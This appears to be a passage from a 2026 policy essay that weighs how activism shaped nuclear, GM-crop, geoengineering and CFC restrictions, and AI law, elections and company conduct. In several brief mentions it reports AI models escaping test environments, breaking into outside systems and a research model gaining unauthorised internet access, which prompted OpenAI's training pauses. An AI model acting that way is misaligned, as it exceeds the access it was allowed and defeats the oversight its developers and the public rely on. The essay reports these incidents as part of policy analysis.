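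Money and energy supplies also influenced governments. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, and the first of those orders came five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Activists' lawsuits contributed to the delays and therefore to the costs, so nobody can neatly separate the effects of activism from those of economics. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* notes that countries with their own oil or gas planned smaller programmes and listened more to critics. But the debates in Germany and France went in opposite directions, even though both countries relied heavily on imported energy.

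Sources also disagree about the effect of accidents. In *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) finds that the 1986 disaster slowed the growth of nuclear power, mainly through construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian takes as evidence that rival energy companies had influenced governments. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* disputes the popular belief that fear after the disaster stopped the industry. Construction starts had peaked about ten years earlier.

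Germany is the clearest case of activists being ready for an accident. Opponents of nuclear power helped to found the Green party, which entered government in 1998 and agreed with the Social Democrats to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, huge crowds protested and the Greens threatened her party in state elections, and Merkel reversed the extension within months. The last reactors closed in April 2023, even though the war in Ukraine had raised energy prices. Belgium passed its own phase-out law in 2003 but repealed it in 2025.

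### Nuclear weapons

States have more reason to keep a weapon than a power station, especially when a rival has it too. But campaigners against nuclear tests helped to win a partial test ban treaty in 1963. Public alarm had grown since 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist, presented the United Nations with a petition from more than 9,000 scientists, and in 1961 the group Women Strike for Peace held marches in dozens of American cities. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave both superpowers a strong reason to reduce tension. They also wanted to make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb.

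The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, and the United States went on to conduct most of its tests there. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested in the atmosphere. The treaty has lasted more than sixty years and greatly reduced fallout, the harm that had frightened the public most, but it did not stop the arms race.

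The freeze campaign of the 1980s wanted to stop the arms race by halting the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Its petitions gathered several million signatures, voters in nine states backed it in referendums, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in support. President Reagan first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating the protesters, then told them "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control "remains an issue", perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons. That remark is better evidence that public pressure mattered to Reagan than his diary entry about *The Day After*.

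But no freeze followed. The 1987 treaty on missiles in Europe also depended on a new Soviet leader, and it lasted only until the United States withdrew in 2019. Harrison reasonably gives protest less credit for the treaties than for Reagan's change of tone.

Activists in Soviet Kazakhstan had a more direct success. A movement that the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started in 1989 forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for that year, and the test site closed two years later. The Soviet state was weakening at the time, which must have helped. Kazakhstan's later decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited owed much to American diplomacy and money.

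### An experiment that never flew

Scientists had detonated hundreds of nuclear weapons before governments restricted testing. Campaigners on superintelligence want to stop a technology before it exists, so Harvard's SCoPEx experiment is a closer comparison. From 2017 its researchers planned to release a small quantity of sunlight-reflecting particles high in the atmosphere, to learn whether such particles could safely cool the planet.

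In 2021 the Harvard team wanted to test its balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding cancellation. They warned of catastrophic consequences if anyone used the technology, and argued that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison dates the letter to February 2022, but this must be a slip for 2021, since Harrison writes in the same passage that the committee postponed the flight "until 2022".

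The decision came so quickly that the letter probably influenced it, but timing can be misleading. Britain's SPICE project, which was to test equipment for the same kind of geoengineering, postponed its experiment on 26 September 2011, before campaigners published their open letter against it later that day. The researchers acted partly because they anticipated opposition. They also had a problem with a patent application by several of their engineers, which the lead scientist gave as the reason for cancelling the experiment in 2012.

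Harvard lost little by stopping SCoPEx, because no product was close to sale and the team could continue its work in the laboratory. The restraint has also been incomplete, since a small American company has released sulphur from balloons, at under 10 grams a flight, and in 2025 a British government agency funded a programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still dominated the research.

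### Restraint without crowds, and campaigns that failed

Governments have also restricted technologies without much of a mass movement. Many countries, for example, banned human cloning soon after Dolly the sheep was cloned. Cloning humans was dangerous, and almost nobody stood to profit from it.

CFCs, the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer, had more financial backing. Two chemists identified the danger in 1974, and environmental groups helped bring about the first American bans by publicising it. Friends of the Earth later organised a successful boycott in Britain. But scientists advising the American government did much of the work on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The chemical company DuPont supported the agreement after realising it could sell the substitutes. Harrison cites an estimate that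 the United States stood to gain about $3.5 trillion from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country acted.

The campaign against modified crops in the United States failed, and it is a useful comparison because it concerned the same seeds. American activists had some advantages. In a Time magazine poll in January 1999, 81% of respondents said they wanted compulsory labels on modified food. In May researchers reported that pollen from modified maize could kill the larvae of monarch butterflies, and McDonald's and other food companies soon promised not to buy modified ingredients.

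Even so, by then farmers were growing genetically modified varieties on more than half of the country's soya acreage, and the government did not make labels compulsory. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) attributes the difference from Europe to weaker public outrage, centralised regulation that shut activists out, and an alliance of farmers and companies that stayed united. In Europe, campaigners had broken up a similar alliance by winning over the retailers.

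### The price of success

A movement's success in restricting a technology is no evidence that it was right about the danger. Geoffrey Miller, who supports a pause on AI, told Harrison that he first wondered what anyone should learn from the opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, since he more or less supports both technologies. He reasonably concluded that campaigners could copy a movement's tactics without sharing its goals.

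Restraining nuclear power may have done enormous harm. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports an estimate by three economists that nearly 400 planned or expected plants were never built because of the panic after Chernobyl, and that each could have saved more than 800,000 years of life by replacing dirtier fuels. Together, these figures imply a loss of more than 300 million years of life. This total assumes that construction would have continued on its earlier trend, which is doubtful if the industry was already in trouble. Activists also share responsibility for the slowdown with the accident, high costs and competing energy companies. But even a hundredth of the total would be about 3 million years of life. Qian adds that the slowdown kept older, less safe reactors running for longer, which is the opposite of what safety campaigners wanted.

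The harm from restricting modified crops is harder to measure. In 2000 an American expert panel endorsed the safety of the modified foods then on sale, but Europeans could still buy ordinary food, so they probably lost little in the short run. The larger loss may be the crops that were never developed. Under the old European rules, approval could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the world's largest companies cut their investment in agriculture or sold those divisions in the late 1990s. *From Streets to Suites* finds that protest against biotechnology also led some German drug companies to shift investment away from domestic projects, although many people who disliked modified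 food presumably did not object to new medicines.

These downsides give campaigners a reason to define narrowly what they want to stop. They don't show that a pause on AI would be a mistake, since that depends on how dangerous AI is.

### How AI compares in late 2026

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no case needed all of them: allies in government, a trigger event, a substitute for the technology, weak commercial stakes, and a point at which one person or institution can block it.

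| Case | Allies in government | Trigger event | Substitute | Commercial stakes | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops in Europe | Green ministers | Mad cow disease | Ordinary crops | High for seed companies, low for shops | A few member states |
| German nuclear power | Greens, later Merkel | Fukushima | Coal, gas and renewables | High | National government |
| Nuclear tests in the air | Heads of government | Fallout, Cuban missile crisis | Underground tests | Low | Each nuclear power, for itself |
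| SCoPEx | Not needed | Planned balloon flight | Laboratory research | Very low | Harvard's committee |
| CFCs | American officials | Ozone hole | New chemicals | Falling | National regulators |

Trigger events are the factor most favourable to AI campaigners. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation were much closer to what they fear than BSE (mad cow disease) was to genetically modified crops, although neither of the AI events killed anyone.

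AI campaigners have more political allies than in 2023, when Harrison saw few politicians who might support a pause. More than 70 British parliamentarians have now backed a ban on superintelligence, but their government rejected it. Backbenchers have less power than Voynet, who could stop a product by withholding her signature, because they can only ask a minister to act.

DuPont had substitutes to sell when CFCs were phased out, but a company whose business is building the most capable AI would have no good substitute to sell during a pause. Its customers could keep using today's models, which would soften the loss for them.

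The commercial stakes have risen. Harrison put OpenAI's value at around $30 billion in 2023, and a share sale in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion. Harrison also took comfort that the biotechnology industry's lobbying, which cost over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, probably exceeded what AI companies were spending in 2023. Since then, Leading the Future alone has raised more than $100 million.

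AI is also harder to block than genetically modified crops. European activists needed only to delay approvals, because companies could not sell a modified crop without one. American and British law let a company train a new model without approval, so government delay leaves the company free to continue. The most promising bottleneck is hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Governments could use this concentration to enforce a halt, but protesters can't do so without them.

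Mikhail Samin, commenting on Harrison's study, objected that AI is more like railways than any of these cases, because the profits are so large and policymakers think their countries must compete. Harrison answered that nuclear power and fossil fuels were also very valuable, and that Reagan's own security advisers had resisted arms control. Those are good replies to the claim that money and strategy always win, but railways are still a discouraging precedent. In Britain each new line needed an act of Parliament, which gave opponents an excellent opportunity to block it. Landowners helped defeat the bill for the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832. The company then offered them more money for their land, and Parliament passed the bill a year later.

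But landowners could accept money because they expected to survive the railway. If AI might kill everyone, compensation is worthless and the companies' own investors are in danger too. Samin wanted policymakers to see AI as more like CFCs, which he thought would require a clear scientific consensus about the threat. A government that believed superintelligence would probably kill its citizens would want to stop its own developers whatever other countries did, just as the United States would have gained by giving up CFCs alone. It would then need a treaty to stop developers elsewhere. Governments that put the danger at a few per cent, or doubt it altogether, will see a pause as a sacrifice that a rival could exploit.

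Governments in that position may prefer a bargain like the 1963 test ban, which stopped the nuclear tests the public could see and let the rest continue underground. For AI, this could mean strict limits on releasing powerful models while companies kept developing them internally. Those limits would not cover the work that most worries campaigners, including using AI to build its successors.

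## What pressure has changed in AI law and company conduct

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated AI models before their release. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Outside auditors would later have checked the developer's compliance every year. The state could have sued if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

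The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with two other groups, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

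### Two state laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. Wiener left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and special liability for disasters, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

SB 53, like the bill Newsom vetoed, applies only to the largest models, so that was probably not his main objection. He seems to have cared more about how much the law required of companies, which was also their complaint. That doesn't prove their lobbying changed his mind, since any governor of California has reasons to protect a large local industry. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report favoured transparency rules, so expert advice probably shaped SB 53 at least as much as public pressure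 did.

Much the same happened in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by state assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of disaster, with fines of up to $30 million. Technology companies pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it, and in December she insisted on wording close to that of SB 53. Transformer ran a headline that week saying she "guts the RAISE Act". The final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but it kept a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and set up an office to oversee the companies.

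Safety advocates won disclosure rules in two large states but lost the provisions that could have stopped a dangerous model. They faced much richer lobbyists. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2025, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Those sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on, but Meta's spending that quarter was still about ten times what PauseAI had spent since 2023. The state laws also gave the industry a new goal, a federal law that could override them. A software trade association responded to SB 53 by asking Congress to "advance a unified, national framework".

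### The vote to keep state laws

Congress had already tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a budget bill. Large technology companies and investors wanted the ban. Most state attorneys general opposed it, along with 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and AI safety groups.

On 30 June, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls its author's complaint at the time that the AI safety field "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

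The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn and a few other Republicans had decided the outcome, and Blackburn had talked about children, musicians and conservative speech, not extinction. AI safety groups were on the winning side, but the vote is better evidence of a broad coalition than of their influence. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress.

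### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act offered them part of what they wanted. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require developers to undergo audits and report incidents, and would replace state rules with uniform national standards.

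The bill then stalled, like the others. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and John Kennedy was about to introduce an AI "kill switch". None of these Senate proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This was a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and intense public attention had not led to a quick vote.

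Public pressure may have helped produce stronger draft AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The paper's table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating.

| Draft | Who tests the models | Main control | Effect on stronger state laws |
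|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves them in force |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Leaves them in force |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, power to block models, liability for harm to others | Leaves them in force |
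| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court order against an imminent danger | Overrides several kinds |

None of these bills is law, but the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners want. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

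In July the companies could expect a federal law that overrode the states, but by December all three main bills left stronger state laws in place. Between those months, AI systems escaped from tests, researchers resigned, and the Democrats won Congress. The election is probably the simplest explanation for the change on state laws, because a party with large majorities has less need to compromise.

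The sponsors cite incidents and expert warnings. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer mentions the same incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", while Maloy wants companies to show they have done their homework. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written five days after Coxon's resignation, Schiff said he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years. Private warnings had evidently reached him, but he introduced the MONITOR Act only after the summer's incidents. Politicians don't list everyone who influenced them, and few would want to credit a pressure group, but their statements are still better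 evidence than the order of events alone.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration currently approves models. The president's new AI task force has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

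The Commerce Department would have had to prove this to a federal court. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have weighed the harm a blocking order did to the company and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode was "viscerally angry" about the draft and pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also have overridden laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hashim thought the draft was better than the July FRONTIER Act in a few respects, including company security.

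Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its published proposals written as a bill. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

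This is one of the clearest effects of pressure in the record, because Anthropic was answering specific objections and changed its position on one of them. It is also small, since Anthropic promised new wording, not a stronger power to block models, and the critics were mostly policy specialists rather than a mass campaign. They could object only because somebody leaked the text. Anthropic had been negotiating in private, and the safety advocates best placed to criticise the draft had no part in those talks.

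### Money in the midterms

Companies and their critics also tried to influence who would be elected to vote on these bills. Most of their money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. The side that wants light regulation spent $27.9 million, and its opponents spent $44.4 million. A different tracker counted $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

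The pro-safety side's recorded spending was about 1.6 times the industry's, although the record may understate the industry's effort. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so much of its money went on things that the $27.9 million figure leaves out. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis in The Intercept, found that the group had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the analysis.

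"Pro-safety" is also a misleading label for readers who associate it with PauseAI. Public First, the largest pro-safety network, depends heavily on Anthropic, which gave the network's nonprofit arm $40 million, twice the amount that Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* had reported earlier.

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Notable general-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
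| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, won a House seat in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money toxic | All the candidates they opposed lost |

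The most expensive contest was Bores's Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI. If the spending against him was meant to scare other politicians away from the subject, it seems to have failed.

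Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Backing candidates in safe seats lets a group claim a high success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the main cryptocurrency network, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

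The pro-safety groups' record needs the same scrutiny, because a group that had backed Democrats at random would also have done well. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together went "11 for 11", but that counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, since both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates who lost were Republicans, in a year when the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's results also followed party lines, as four of the five Republicans Gage names among its candidates lost, while its Democrats won, including Wiener, who takes over Pelosi's old seat.

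### Did AI decide votes?

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) gave AI more weight in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, crediting anger over data centres with helping the Democrats in key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* likewise attributed their victories partly to anxiety about AI.

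Hashim's judgement fits the results better than the stronger view does, since Republicans with the safety groups' support mostly lost along with their party. The best figure for the stronger view is from an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres can truthfully give that answer and would have voted Democratic anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

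AI could still have mattered indirectly. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that it touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. Campaign advertising supports this. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races with messages about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned them between 2020 and 2024. Most of the messages tied the companies to living costs or political corruption, and only some warned about AI's dangers. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to call it a winning one, but candidates don't usually pay for advertisements they haven't tested.

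How the winners interpret the result may matter more than why people voted for them. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the public backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim thinks members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less. He expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Leading the Future still has money and says it is planning for 2028.

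### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres had a much clearer victory. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which put conditions on operators that want tax breaks.

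The effect of public pressure is easier to establish in these town votes than anywhere else in AI politics, because the voters made the decision themselves. The measures also had an immediate effect beyond those towns. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, local residents would have slowed AI development more than any campaign about extinction has.

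But the results are almost no evidence of whether voters believe in extinction risk. The ballot measures were about land, tax breaks and construction, and people could vote yes because of water, noise or their electricity bills. The measures also appeared in places where opponents had already organised, so 40 out of 41 is not an estimate of national opinion. Someone who voted for a ban in Edgewater may use a chatbot every day and not object to a more capable one that runs in another state.

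### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, the company announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

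The August pause came four weeks after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's resignation can't have caused it, because he resigned three weeks after the pause. David Robinson's essay about OpenAI's culture came too late to cause the second pause, which had ended two days earlier. Students occupied OpenAI's Washington office on 10 August, but their complaints had little to do with how the company trains models.

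Regulators are a more serious possibility, because a company that expects investigators has good reason to stop and document its precautions. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to restrict and fine AI companies, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer, and CBS News reported the subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

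The incidents are still the best explanation for the pauses. OpenAI's changes match the failure it described, although a company may prefer a technical explanation to admitting that outsiders influenced it. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to calm the public, it might have paused when Coxon's posts were most prominent. It paused 12 days later, after a new containment failure. Public attention may help explain why the second pause covered so much more than the first.

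Neither stoppage was the pause that campaigners demand. A single company stopped some of its work for at most two weeks each time, then resumed it. In a more lasting change, OpenAI now requires a review before it gives a research model to its own staff. This requirement at least applies to internal work that most laws don't cover.

### Britain's proposed compact

The British government has responded to pressure for binding rules by proposing international principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, announces that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

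A G20 agreement would include the United States and China, the countries that matter most, but it would also need their consent, which gives Britain a reason to keep the text mild. Its four subjects do not include a prohibition on superintelligence, which more than 70 parliamentarians had supported in September. Andy Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Campaigners who asked for both a law and a treaty may therefore have to wait for the law while diplomats negotiate something weaker than the treaty they wanted.

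### What charities may do

Campaigners' legal status limits how they can respond. Many American groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity may not support or oppose any candidate, and it may lobby only as an insubstantial part of its work.

Because "insubstantial" is vague, a charity can choose instead to follow a formula that limits its lobbying to 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with an overall maximum of $1 million. It can spend no more than a quarter of this allowance on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity with a budget of $500,000 could spend $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on public appeals. The formula reaches its $1 million maximum at a budget of $17 million,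 which is what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2024.

Charities can do plenty of campaigning that doesn't count as lobbying. They can explain extinction risk without mentioning specific legislation, or talk to an agency about its regulations. Volunteers' unpaid time doesn't count as spending under the formula, which helps groups that depend on them. Campaigning on a local ballot measure counts as lobbying, not electioneering, so a charity can take sides on one about a data centre. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent starts to count as legislation when American representatives begin negotiating it. Charities can therefore call for an AI treaty fairly freely now, but their lobbying limits would apply once negotiations began, when their support would be most useful.

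Charities that want to campaign more freely usually set up a second organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. It can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work isn't its main activity, but its donors can't claim a tax deduction. Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying. These rules make it easier to fund research and public education than a campaign for a particular bill. In Britain, a group whose purpose is to change the law can't be a charity.

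### Telling influence from coincidence

Researchers will struggle to work out what campaigners achieved in 2026 because the models' escapes, the resignations, the protests, the lobbying and the election all pushed in roughly the same direction within about four months. Groups also tend to ask for things that politicians are already considering, so a request followed by a concession is weak evidence of influence.

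Internal documents would help most in explaining company decisions. They could show whether OpenAI's managers discussed regulators, staff or protesters before each pause. Congressional subpoenas may produce such records after January, and so might the lawsuit filed by the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits. Researchers could also compare how companies responded to similar incidents. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. If the companies that faced the most public pressure made the biggest changes afterward, the pressure probably mattered.

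Comparing Republicans whom Public First supported with Republicans in similar districts whom it didn't would help show whether its support affected elections. If the two groups lost by about the same margin, the endorsement and money made little difference.

Lobbying is the easiest form of pressure to test, because a group with limited staff can't brief every legislator at once. It could pick half the members of Congress at random to brief first, then count how many in each group had sponsored a relevant bill six months later. If 10% would do so without a briefing and 20% with one, about 200 legislators in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five, and Congress has 535 voting members. Legislators talk to one another, which would make briefings look less effective than they are. ControlAI didn't choose at random which lawmakers to brief, so it can't know how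 many would have acted anyway.
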